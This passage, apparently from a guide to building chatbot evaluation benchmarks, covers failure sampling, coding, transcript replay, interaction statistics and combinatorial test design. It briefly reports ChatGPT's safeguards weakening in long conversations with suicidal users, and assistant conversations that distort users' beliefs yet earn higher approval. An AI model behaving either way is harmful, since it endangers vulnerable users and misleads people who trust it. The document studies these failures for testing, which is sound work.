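Relying on user complaints to find failures would miss most of them, according to *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). Potts and Sudhof had a language model label a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, the public chat log described earlier. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failures were visible in another 12% and mixed in the remaining 9%.

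The 79% is probably too high for conversations in which people had a chance to complain. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The most common label was "the walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end, but a user who got a good answer may also leave without replying.

Potts and Sudhof checked the labels by comparing two models, which agreed on 94% of conversations. But both models worked from the same short summary of each conversation, so their agreement doesn't show that the summary was right. When the models read the transcripts instead, agreement fell to 86%. Even if the true figure is closer to half, a builder who studies only complaints would miss a large group of failures.

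User ratings can be misleading as well as incomplete. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received more approval than average. A benchmark builder who studied only low-rated conversations would therefore tend to miss them.

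A random sample avoids these biases but contains few examples of rare failures. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At a rate of one in a thousand, a random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain about two such cases and have a 14% chance of containing none. The builder therefore needs a random sample to estimate how common failures are, and reported or flagged conversations to find enough rare failures to study.

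The two samples need different weights in any overall estimate. Suppose a shop's assistant has 10,000 conversations, of which customers reported 200. The builder reads all 200 reported conversations and finds 120 failures, then reads 400 of the other 9,800 and finds 40. That is a failure rate of 10% in the second sample, which implies about 980 failures among the 9,800 unreported conversations. Adding the 120 reported failures gives an estimated total of 1,100, or 11% of all conversations. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 27% (160 of 600).

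### Asking users what they wanted

Some failures can't be seen in the transcript because only the user knows what a useful answer would have been. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that links a ChatGPT conversation to the user's purpose, a note on how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 25 students supplied 194 usable conversations. The average rating was 4.19, but the students' notes and ratings indicated that 45 conversations (23%) had failed in some way.

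In one conversation, the student wrote 16 follow-up messages and gave a rating of 4. Nothing in the transcript suggested a problem, but the student reported in a note that about 10% of the content was inaccurate, including some citations. Someone reading only the transcript or only the rating would have counted the conversation as a success.

Users' notes have the opposite weakness. Ojewale and colleagues counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one, so a student who believed a false answer would have reported a success. They therefore treat their seven cases of factual error as a minimum. The students also chose which conversations to submit, so the 23% figure doesn't estimate the rate across all their use. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding a random sample to measure the difference. A builder should combine users' notes with a check by someone who knows the subject.

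### Coding conditions separately from outcomes

Benchmark builders code a conversation by recording its features under fixed headings, so that they can count and compare them. Many lists of failures record only outcomes, such as "wrong answer" or "user gave up", but finding multiple causes also requires recording the conditions under which each outcome occurred. Sharma and colleagues, for example, recorded signs that a user was vulnerable separately from signs that the conversation might mislead them. Risk mostly rose with the severity of the vulnerability. This association doesn't prove that vulnerability caused the risk, but it makes vulnerability a condition worth testing.

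For each conversation, the coders should record:

- what the user was trying to do, from the user's own account if possible
- the conditions present before anything went wrong, such as a missing detail or a change of topic
- the first reply in which the failure appeared
- the outcome, and whether the user noticed the problem

The position of the failure matters because a failure can partly cause some of the conditions found with it, such as a long conversation. In the MonitrLLM pilot, conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time and those without failed 12% of the time. Length may have contributed to these failures, but people also write more messages when the first answer is bad. Coders can separate the two explanations by counting only the messages before the failure.

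Researchers also need to code successful conversations. If a change of topic occurs in 60% of failed conversations and 60% of successful ones, its frequency in the failures is not evidence that it contributes to them.

Two people should code each conversation independently. In the pilot, two researchers read the student's purpose and note before the transcript, and settled disagreements by pointing to specific passages. Reading in that order helps coders judge the outcome, but it is less suitable for recording conditions, because someone who knows that a conversation failed may look harder for reasons. A builder can avoid this by having coders record conditions first, from the messages before the failure and from matching stretches of successful conversations.

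Simple percentage agreement can be misleading for rare conditions. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each mark a missing detail in 10% of conversations and agree on 90% of all conversations. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. They need a clearer definition of "missing detail" before anyone relies on the counts.

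Coders cannot explain every failure. Ojewale and colleagues put 11 of their 45 failures in a category for dissatisfaction with no identifiable cause. Keeping such a category is better than forcing a cause onto every failure, and its size shows how many failures the codes leave unexplained.

### Checking a list of failures against new conversations

A list of failure types will fit the conversations that inspired it, so it needs a check on others. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, did this for a Chinese benchmark of long conversations. Reviewers first read failed conversations from a large commercial chatbot, with identifying information removed or masked. They identified six recurring mechanisms:

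- forgetting a detail that the user mentioned in passing
- missing some of many accumulated instructions
- using a value that the user has since changed
- choosing the wrong object from several similar ones
- acting before the agreed conditions for action are met
- misunderstanding what a word such as "it" refers to

They also found three conditions that made all of these more difficult, namely long conversations, unrelated topics and colloquial phrasing.

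For the check, Ye and colleagues drew 2,000 other conversations from a pool that an earlier filter had marked as likely to contain problems. A language model labelled the 1,875 usable records and found a substantive problem in 1,354 (72%). Because the pool was filtered, this percentage is not the chatbot's normal failure rate. Of the 1,354 conversations with problems, 643 (47.5%) matched one of the six mechanisms and 711 did not. Most of the 711 involved invented claims, failures of tools or text generation, missing or cut-off answers, lack of subject knowledge, or problems with safety and refusals.

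Ye and colleagues leave these out because they are not mainly failures to keep track of a conversation. That is reasonable for their benchmark, but a builder looking for multi-factor failures should keep them. If a tool fails and the assistant then invents the result, the failure has two causes. The audit would not show this, because the labelling model recorded only the most severe problem in each conversation. A builder adapting the method should allow several codes per conversation and note their order.

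The finished benchmark has 209 tasks of 12 to 76 turns each. All are rewritten or synthetic, so they contain no real user's words. In one task, a user mentions cat hair on the couch, talks about other things for more than 40 turns, and then asks for ten flowers for the home, suggesting lilies, which are deadly to cats. The failure depends on the passing mention of cat hair, the long interval, and a final request that draws attention to lilies. Grok 4.5 failed a pet-safety task of this kind differently. It accounted for the cat and the danger of lilies, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats.

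GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so this score doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.5 fails in ordinary use. Most tasks target a single mechanism, and Ye and colleagues recommend combining mechanisms in future tests.

### Replaying a conversation with one condition removed

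Coding shows which conditions were present in a failed conversation, but some of them may not have contributed to the failure. To test whether a condition contributed, a benchmark builder can rerun the conversation without it and see whether the failure disappears.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used replay to test whether a model's own earlier replies cause later mistakes. They gave five models 627 tasks in two forms, either as one complete instruction or with the details revealed over several messages. All five scored 0.14 to 0.22 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the details were spread over several messages, so newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna still have this weakness.

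They then replayed the recorded user messages but replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, because large effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Removing earlier replies helped most when the model had to call software functions and hurt when it had to write code, perhaps because its earlier drafts were useful.

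The replacement also made the conversation shorter, which could itself have caused the improvement. Li and colleagues therefore repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On the 264 conversations in this comparison, the improvement was almost the same with short replacements (0.069) as with long ones (0.068).

To find out which reply mattered, they replaced the replies one at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the complete instruction. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements may be due to chance, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and a model may give a different answer each time it runs. If rerunning a failed conversation unchanged succeeded 10% of the time, six reruns would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations (1 − 0.9⁶).

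Li and colleagues addressed this by comparing edited replays with unedited ones in 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. The edited versions still scored 0.085 higher on average. Of 219 replacements, 57 improved the result compared with the unedited replay, 35 made it worse and 127 changed nothing. Results varied considerably between runs, even at a temperature of zero. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

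A builder can apply the same method to conditions that come from the user. Take the pharmacy assistant from the first section, which guessed a child's weight when a customer wrote in broken English and forgot to mention it. The builder runs the original conversation and three edited versions ten times each. The results might look like this:

| Version | Wrong doses in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 9 |
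| Fluent English, weight missing | 1 |
| Broken English, weight included | 0 |
| Different broken English, weight missing | 8 |

Removing either condition almost always prevents the failure, so both contributed to it in this conversation. The last version is a control that changes the words but keeps both conditions, and it shows that rewording alone did not cause the improvement. If the assistant had also guessed the weight when the message was in fluent English, the builder could drop the broken English as a cause of this failure.

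In a replay, the recorded user cannot respond to a changed reply, a limit that Li and colleagues also note. If the assistant now asks for the child's weight, but the next recorded message is "thank you", the rest of the conversation no longer makes sense. The builder should either stop at the reply where the failure first appeared or use a reactive test. Replay also identifies causes only in the replayed conversations, so measuring how strongly conditions interact in general requires a designed experiment.

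### When distress and a long conversation combine

Some combinations of causes are rare but too serious to leave out. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Testing only short conversations with distressed users, or only long conversations about ordinary subjects, could miss this failure.

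The meaning of a request can also depend on what the user said earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that seem ordinary on their own but not after earlier signs of distress, including signs in a separate conversation. A test that contains only the final request would count an unsafe answer as a success.

Random sampling finds few failures with several causes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so a random sample of 1,000 users would include one or two. OpenAI instead built a test set of long conversations from real scenarios that were especially likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations.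 Labelling responses is difficult even for specialists. Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable.

OpenAI's August statement gives no failure rates by conversation length, and length may not be the only cause. People who talk to a chatbot for hours may be more distressed, or may have repeatedly pressed it to change its answer. A benchmark builder could separate these explanations with test conversations written with clinicians, which avoids replaying a real person's crisis. One version would keep the early sign of distress and the final request but remove everything between them. Another would replace that middle with an equally long exchange about something harmless. If the model fails only with the original middle, what the user and model said there matters more than the length.

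### Deciding which factors to test

A condition belongs on the list of factors if it was present before the failure and either the coded conversations or a replay suggest that it contributed. The builder must also be able to add or remove the condition and define the correct response with and without it. For example, the assistant should give the right dose if it has the child's weight, and otherwise ask for it.

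The studies above suggest several combinations, each with a version that could test one of its conditions:

| Combination | Suggested by | Version with one condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete description, and a model that doesn't ask for more | Bean and colleagues | Add the missing symptom to the first message |
| Several suggested conditions, and a user who can't judge them | Bean and colleagues | Show the user only the correct suggestion |
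| Detail mentioned in passing, and a long interval | Ye and colleagues | Repeat the detail just before the final request |
| Mistaken early reply, and a later request that builds on it | Li and colleagues | Replace the early reply with a neutral one |
| Early sign of distress, and a long conversation | OpenAI | Remove the messages in between |

Replaying recorded messages can test all of these combinations except the one where the model gives several suggestions to a user who can't judge them. That failure lies in what the user does with the reply, so the builder needs real participants or a simulated user that makes the same mistakes people do.

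## Designing tests that combine several conditions

After choosing the factors, a benchmark builder must decide which combinations to test and how many conversations to run for each. Measuring how strongly two conditions interact requires many conversations for each of a few combinations. A search for unknown failures needs to cover many combinations, but it can start with only a few conversations for each.

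### The interaction effect as a difference of differences

The smallest design that can measure an interaction has four groups of conversations, or cells. One has neither condition, one has only condition A, one has only condition B, and one has both. Let their success rates be s₀₀, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₁₁. Adding A changes the success rate by s₁₀ − s₀₀ when B is absent and by s₁₁ − s₀₁ when B is present. The interaction effect is the difference between these two changes:

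interaction effect = (s₁₁ − s₀₁) − (s₁₀ − s₀₀)

If it is zero, the separate effects add up. If it is negative, the two conditions together do more harm than their sum predicts.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) provide an example with real people in *Lost in Simulation*, a study of simulated users. They asked Americans to complete online shopping tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard, with a customer-service agent that ran on GPT-4o. Some participants spoke Standard American English and others spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. The table gives the agent's success rates.

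| Age | Standard American English | AAVE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points |

The agent's success rate was 2.9 points higher for the oldest group than for the youngest among speakers of Standard American English, but 7.6 points lower among speakers of AAVE. The interaction effect is therefore −7.6 − 2.9 = −10.5 points. If the effects of dialect and age simply added up, the agent would have succeeded on 43.9% of the older AAVE speakers' tasks (49.2 − 8.2 + 2.9), not 33.4%.

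### How certain the dialect-by-age result is

Each success rate has its own sampling error, and an interaction effect combines four of them. If each cell has n conversations and a success rate of s, the standard error of the interaction is:

standard error = √(sum over the four cells of s(1 − s)/n)

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each of three groups but only 22 for the oldest AAVE group. Each person completed four tasks, which makes about 160 conversations in each of the larger groups and 88 in the smallest. The estimated interaction then has a standard error of about 8.5 points and a 95% interval from −27 to +6, so the results are consistent with both a very large interaction and none.

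This calculation treats all conversations as independent. If each person's four results correlate with one another at 0.2, the margin of error grows from about 17 points to 21.

The paper describes the disparities as "compounding significantly with age", based on regressions that adjust for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The coefficients are differences in the log-odds of success. Across all ages, the coefficient for dialect was 0.61 (p < 0.001). In separate regressions for each age group, it was 0.67 for people aged 35 to 54 (p = 0.01) and 1.24 for those 55 and over (p = 0.001).

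These p-values are good evidence of a dialect gap in both age groups, but they don't test whether the gap grows with age. The coefficients differ by 0.57. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.26 and 0.38, so the standard error of that difference is about 0.46. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. A single regression with a term for dialect multiplied by age would test this directly, but Seshadri and colleagues don't report one.

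Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that researchers often mistakenly conclude that they have found an interaction because an effect is statistically significant in one group and not in another. The two effects may be nearly the same size, so researchers have to test whether the difference between them is statistically significant.

Even a precise estimate would not show that dialect and age caused the failures. All the AAVE speakers in the study were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were White, so dialect and race varied together. A benchmark builder can't assign participants an age or a native dialect, but can assign many other factors, such as whether the first message leaves out a detail, and these give clearer evidence about causes.

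### Percentage points and odds can disagree

Whether the effects of two conditions add up depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose an assistant succeeds 90% of the time, and either condition alone lowers this to 80%. If the effects add in percentage points, the assistant should succeed 70% of the time under both conditions. On the odds scale, each condition alone lowers the odds of success from 9 to 1 to 4 to 1, which multiplies them by 4/9. Multiplying by 4/9 twice gives odds of 16 to 9, or a 64% success rate. If the assistant succeeds 67% of the time under both conditions, the interaction is harmful in percentage points, because the result is worse than predicted, but protective in odds, because it is better than predicted.

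Data Colada similarly warns that in logit regressions, which work in log-odds, the sign of an interaction's coefficient may not match the sign of its effect. In the shopping study, the raw success rates show a wider dialect gap among older people on both scales.

The builder should choose the scale for measuring interactions before seeing the results. Percentage points suit a benchmark about users, since a ten-point drop in the success rate always means ten more failures per hundred conversations. But a success rate can't fall much when it is already near 0% or rise much when it is near 100%, so an interaction measured in points may only reflect that limit.

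### How many conversations an interaction needs

Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. For this, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Suppose success rates are near 50% and each of the four cells has n conversations. The average effect of a condition, or main effect, compares two of the cells with the other two and has a standard error of 0.5/√n. An interaction has a standard error of 1/√n, twice as large. To detect an effect of 10 points, the builder needs:

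- for a main effect, n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.10)² = 196 conversations per cell, or 784 in total
- for an interaction, n = (2.8 × 1 / 0.10)² = 784 conversations per cell, or 3,136 in total

Detecting an interaction therefore requires four times the sample needed to detect a main effect of the same size. By a similar calculation, the shopping study would have needed about 685 conversations per cell to detect an interaction of 10.5 points with 80% power.

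Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which increases the required sample further. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes an interaction half the size of the main effect. Halving the effect quadruples the sample again, to 3,136 conversations per cell in this example. A study with 80% power for the main effect would have only 10% power for such an interaction. The few estimates that reached statistical significance would be more than three times too large on average, because only exaggerated estimates would reach it.

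The factor of 16 applies only when the interaction is half the average effect. For example, if a condition has an effect of 15 points in one group and 25 in another, its average effect is 20 and the interaction is 10, so detecting the interaction requires 16 times as many conversations as detecting the average effect. If the effects are 10 and 30, the interaction equals the average effect and requires four times as many. If they are 0 and 40, the interaction is twice the average effect and requires no more conversations than the average effect does.

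The strongest multi-factor failures have this last pattern. Suppose the pharmacy assistant responds correctly 90% of the time in three of the four cells, but only 50% of the time when a customer both writes in broken English and leaves out the child's weight. The interaction is −40 percentage points, and about 26 conversations per cell are enough to detect it with 80% power. A small study can therefore be a first step in looking for failures of this kind, but a null result wouldn't rule out a smaller interaction.

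Adding a second factor to an existing study without enlarging the cells is a common mistake. Data Colada's example starts with a two-cell study that has 80% power. If the researcher adds two cells of the same size and the new factor eliminates the original effect, the power to detect the interaction is only 51%. If the new factor removes only 70% of the effect, keeping 80% power takes four times as many people per cell, so a two-cell study of 100 people becomes a four-cell study of 800.

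A builder needs fewer conversations if each task is run in all four cells, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out when the cells are subtracted. If results for the same task have a correlation of r across cells, the required sample per cell is multiplied by 1 − r. With a correlation of 0.5, 392 tasks run in all four cells give the same precision as 784 unrelated conversations per cell. This is easy with simulated users, but real people would remember the task, so each person should get a different task in each condition.

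### Full and fractional factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of settings. Four factors with two settings each make 16 cells, and ten such factors make 1,024. Increasing the settings to six for each of four factors makes 6⁴ = 1,296 cells.

In a factorial design, every conversation contributes to the estimate of every effect. A four-factor design with 196 conversations in each of its 16 cells has 3,136 in total, the number needed to detect a 10-point interaction in any of the six pairs of factors. Six separate four-cell experiments would need 18,816 conversations for the same precision. However, if no interactions exist and each of the six tests uses the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. The builder should confirm any surprising result with new conversations.

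A fractional factorial design tests only a selected subset of the combinations. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with three on-off switches and four tests. Across the four tests, each pair of switches takes each of its four possible settings exactly once. The table applies this pattern to the pharmacy assistant, with conversation length as a third factor that has no effect.

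| Test | Broken English | Weight missing | Long conversation | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 90% |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | 90% |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 90% |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | 50% |

The only problem is the combination of broken English and a missing weight, which occurs here in a short conversation. This lowers the average for short conversations to 70%, compared with 90% for long ones, so longer conversations appear to help. The design can't separate the effect of length from the interaction between the other two factors, and running more conversations in these four cells won't fix that.

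Some fractions avoid this problem. With five factors, a suitable half of the 32 combinations can measure every main effect and every interaction between two factors, as long as interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Before using any fraction, the builder should list the effects it can't separate and make sure none is an interaction the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Covering arrays

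A covering array is a set of tests that includes every pair of settings, or every triple or larger group, at least once. It can be small because each test covers many combinations. Kuhn and colleagues show an array of 13 tests that covers every triple of settings for ten on-off factors, compared with 1,024 tests for the full factorial. The number of tests grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of factors.

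For four factors with six settings each, the minimum sizes are as follows:

| Coverage | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every pair of settings | 36 |
| Every triple of settings | 216 |
| Every combination of all four | 1,296 |

Any two of the factors have 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of settings, so covering them all takes at least 36 tests. Arrays that cover all pairs or triples are usually larger than the minimum possible size, because they can't always avoid repeating combinations.

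Software engineers use covering arrays because most software failures depend on only a few factors. Kuhn and colleagues collected studies of six kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that a given number of factors, or fewer, could trigger.

| Software | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
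| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% |

None of the failures took more than six factors to trigger. Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, while the other errors occurred naturally. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page last updated in 2024, still gives six as the limit for all or nearly all failures.

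Single factors explained only 17% to 68% of the failures, which is a good reason to test more than one factor at a time. The figures are weaker evidence of how many factors a chatbot test needs to combine. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures involve few factors because programs contain few decisions that depend on many variables. In the aircraft software they examined, about 94% of decisions depended on one or two variables. A language model doesn't work through a list of written conditions, so its failures may depend on more factors, or on gradual changes in many of them.

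### Why covering a combination does not measure its effect

Unlike most ordinary software, a chatbot can give different answers to the same input, so a single test may miss a fault. If a combination of conditions makes an assistant fail 20% of the time, one conversation has an 80% chance of missing the problem. The benchmark builder needs to run 14 conversations with that combination for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

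False leads are also common. If an assistant fails 10% of the time under all conditions, an array of 40 tests will produce about four failures even though there are no interactions. With four factors, each failed test contains six pairs of settings, and the result doesn't show whether any pair caused the failure.

To find the cause of a failure, Kuhn and colleagues rule out any combination of conditions that also appears in a passing test. This works if a faulty combination always causes a failure. With a chatbot, a single correct answer could rule out the real cause.

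A covering array is therefore best for finding combinations that deserve a closer look:

1. Run each test in the array several times, and rank the tests by failure rate.
2. Rerun the worst ones with new tasks. Some will have ranked high by chance, so their original failure rates will be too high on average.
3. For each combination that still fails often, remove one factor at a time to find the pair or triple responsible.
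4. Measure the interaction in a factorial design with enough conversations per cell.

The order of events can matter too. For example, a correction may have a different effect before a long digression than after it. One sequence of events and its reverse are enough to cover every pair in both orders, provided that both make sense as conversations. Like other covering tests, these will find candidate failures but won't measure the effect of order.

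### Concurrent shifts in images

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies of combined conditions. It tests 26 methods on 168 pairings of training and test data from eight image datasets, and analyses more than 100,000 models. For *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Robey, Hassani and Pappas built four image sets with two simultaneous shifts each, mainly to test a training method.

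Jeon and colleagues used labelled attributes, such as shape and colour, to create three kinds of shift between training and test data:

- **A misleading correlation.** In training, nearly all squares are red and nearly all hearts are blue. In the test, shape and colour are unrelated.
- **Uneven data.** Red objects are rare in training but as common as others in the test.
- **Unseen values.** Blue objects appear only in the test.

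On average, accuracy fell as the number of shifts increased. But the misleading correlation lowered accuracy more than the other two shifts combined, and adding them to it caused almost no further loss. This may be a floor effect. When three shapes appear in random colours, a classifier that judges shape by colour is right a third of the time, the same as guessing, so another shift can hardly lower its score. A benchmark builder who sees a small combined effect should check whether one condition has already reduced accuracy to chance.

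Some training methods improved performance under several shifts, even when they were designed for only one. Training on altered copies of images also improved accuracy without any shift, so part of its gain under shift came from better general performance rather than greater robustness.

Jeon and colleagues also had too few examples of some combinations of attributes to make all the training sets the same size, which a fair comparison requires. They therefore based their comparison of single and combined shifts mainly on two datasets, one of simple drawn shapes and one of celebrity photographs. In another dataset of drawn shapes, the training sets ranged from 49 to 624 images, so the scores also reflected the amount of training data.

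### Combined disturbances in tool use

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested how well seven models use software tools, such as a calendar or a database. The researchers altered the tools' names and descriptions, the user's request, the results the tools returned, or the conditions under which the tools ran, for example by adding a timeout. Without alterations, the models succeeded 97.9% of the time.

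They also tested five pairs of alterations at medium and heavy severity. The first three rows below give the average results. The last two are calculated from those averages, so the final row is approximate.

| | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Both alterations together | 44.8% | 20.0% |
| The more harmful alteration alone | 62.1% | 29.2% |
| Average of the two alterations alone | 75.4% | 50.7% |
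| Prediction if the losses add up | 52.9% | 3.5% |
| Prediction if the failures are independent | about 56% | about 22% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that combined alterations often interact harmfully, because success was lower than with the more harmful alteration alone. As with the robot-control tests described earlier, this drop doesn't prove an interaction, so the additive prediction is a better comparison. At medium severity, the additive prediction is 2 × 75.4 − 97.9 = 52.9%, and the models did 8 points worse. At heavy severity, they did 16 points better than the additive prediction and about as well as expected if failures were independent. Only the medium tests therefore provide evidence of a harmful interaction.

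Even that evidence is modest, because each model was tested on only 16 cases for each pair at each severity. This gives a single result a margin of error of about 24 points. The average at medium severity combines 560 responses, so its margin would be about 4 points if the responses were independent. But if the models were tested on the same 80 cases and tended to fail on the same ones, the margin could be as large as 11 points.

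The choice of pairs also affects the average. Zheng and colleagues left out pairs on which nearly every model failed, since these can't separate good models from bad ones. They also left out pairs whose conditions can't sensibly occur together. For instance, a tool can't return misleading results if a timeout has stopped it from returning any. The average therefore describes the five pairs they kept, not combinations in general.

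Two pairs of alterations caused the largest losses relative to the more harmful single alteration in each pair. Both pairs included competing pieces of evidence in a tool's results, combined with either a set of easily confused tools or a request with conflicting instructions. In both pairs, the model was already uncertain about what to do when it had to choose between the pieces of evidence. Failures in conversation build up over several steps in a similar way, so these pairs are good candidates for a larger factorial test.

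### Searching for severe but faithful combinations

*TESTNAV* searches for combinations of artificial alterations that harm performance while keeping the input close to the original. It uses four alterations for each of four benchmarks in image recognition, paraphrase detection and programming. Each alteration has six settings, from none to severe, which gives 1,296 combinations per benchmark. The researchers also tested all of these combinations to check the search.

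They looked for combinations on the Pareto front. A combination is on the front if no other does more harm without changing the text more, or changes the text less without doing less harm. For example, a combination that lowers accuracy by 20 points and leaves the text 70% similar to the original isn't on the front if another lowers accuracy by 30 points and leaves it 80% similar.

Each benchmark had two measures of similarity, which made eight fronts with 170 entries. Of these entries, 140 combined two or more alterations, so testing only single alterations would have missed most of them. But single alterations made up 18% of the entries and only 1.5% of all the sets of alterations, so they were far more likely than combinations to reach a front. A builder should include the single alterations before searching the combinations.

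The search had to test between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find the entire front. It found fronts earlier than three simpler searches in three of the eight cases, including both image cases, but one of the simpler searches did better in the other five. A builder who can test only 5% of the combinations is unlikely to find every important failure with any of these searches.

The measure of similarity affects which failures count. For the image benchmark, two measures each produced a front with 27 entries, but 6 of those entries combined three or four alterations under one measure and 16 did under the other. Similarity also doesn't guarantee that the right answer stays the same. Removing "not" from a sentence barely changes its spelling but can reverse its meaning, while rewriting it in another dialect may change most of the words without changing the meaning. For conversations, a better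 test of fidelity is whether people can still understand the request and agree on the correct response.

A search for the worst combinations also tends to exaggerate their effects. Some of the 1,296 results will look unusually bad by chance, especially on a small benchmark such as the set of 164 programming problems. The builder should retest the selected combinations on problems not used in the search.

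### Using combinations that occur in real conversations

Most of the factors in these experiments are artificial. Programs generated the misspellings, confusing tool names and damaged images. The celebrity photographs were real, but the mixtures were chosen artificially. The results show that combinations can matter, but not how often people encounter them.

A builder can make the factors more realistic by using natural material for at least one of them. For the pharmacy assistant, second-language speakers could write their own questions about children's medicines. The builder would then remove the child's weight from half the questions and leave the other wording unchanged. This keeps the language natural and still allows a controlled comparison between questions with and without the weight.

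The frequencies should come from a random sample of coded conversations. Suppose that in 2,000 conversations with the pharmacy assistant, 200 customers write in broken English, 400 leave out the child's weight, and 90 do both. If the two conditions were unrelated, only about 40 customers would do both. The combination is more than twice as common as that, so the test design should include it.

The builder should also weight each cell by its observed frequency when calculating an overall score. With the success rates used earlier, the unweighted average of the four cells is 80%, but the assistant's success rate in use would be about 88% because only 4.5% of real conversations have both conditions. The builder should report the four separate rates alongside the overall score.

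Some combinations are impossible. For example, a single-message conversation can't contain a detail that the user mentioned 20 messages earlier. With ACTS, NIST's free program for generating covering arrays, the builder can specify constraints to exclude such combinations before creating the tests. But if an excluded combination is one of the four needed to measure an interaction between two conditions, the builder needs to choose different settings for those conditions.

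A combination that is possible but missing from a sample needs more care. If it appears in none of 2,000 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, which would be about 1,500 cases a month for an assistant with a million monthly conversations.

Rare combinations should stay in the benchmark if the harm is serious. Suppose a combination occurs once in 10,000 conversations and leads to a wrong dose 30% of the time. With a million conversations a month, that would mean 30 wrong doses a month. The builder can run as many test conversations with a rare combination as with a common one, so rarity in the log doesn't have to make the estimated failure rate less precise.

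Rare combinations should also stay in if the users are likely to change. Kuhn and colleagues describe software that runs for months without trouble and then fails when its use grows suddenly, because new customers bring combinations of values that had not occurred before. A log of current users will underrepresent combinations that are common among people the service has not yet reached or who tried it and left. If a pharmacy plans to offer its assistant in a new region, the builder should include combinations likely to occur there, even if they are almost absent from the existing log.

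## Turning a failed conversation into a repeatable interactive test

A logged failure happened once, with one user and one version of an assistant. To use it in a benchmark, a builder needs a test that keeps the conditions behind the failure and can be run on other models.

Suppose a customer chats with a clothing shop's assistant on a Monday. She wants to exchange a jacket for a medium and mentions she leaves for a trip on Friday. After some questions about washing and gift cards, she asks the assistant to send a large instead. The medium would have arrived on Wednesday, but the large won't arrive until the following Tuesday. The assistant books the delivery without warning her that the jacket will arrive after she leaves.

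A builder can turn this conversation into a test in three ways:

- **Fixed transcript.** The model receives the customer's recorded messages, whatever it replies.
- **Staged release.** The builder splits a complete request into pieces, and a simulated user reveals them over several messages.
- **Reactive test.** A simulated user with a goal, some facts and rules of behaviour responds to each of the model's replies.

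### Replaying a fixed transcript

With a fixed transcript, the builder can keep the recorded replies and have the model write only the last one, or keep only the customer's messages and have the model write every reply. Both versions are easy to run and repeat. They suit a shop that has changed its assistant and wants to know whether the assistant still makes the same mistake at the same point. Replay can also help find the causes of a failure, as described earlier.

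The format works less well for comparing models, because the recorded customer can't respond to a new model's questions and the transcript reflects the original model's behaviour.

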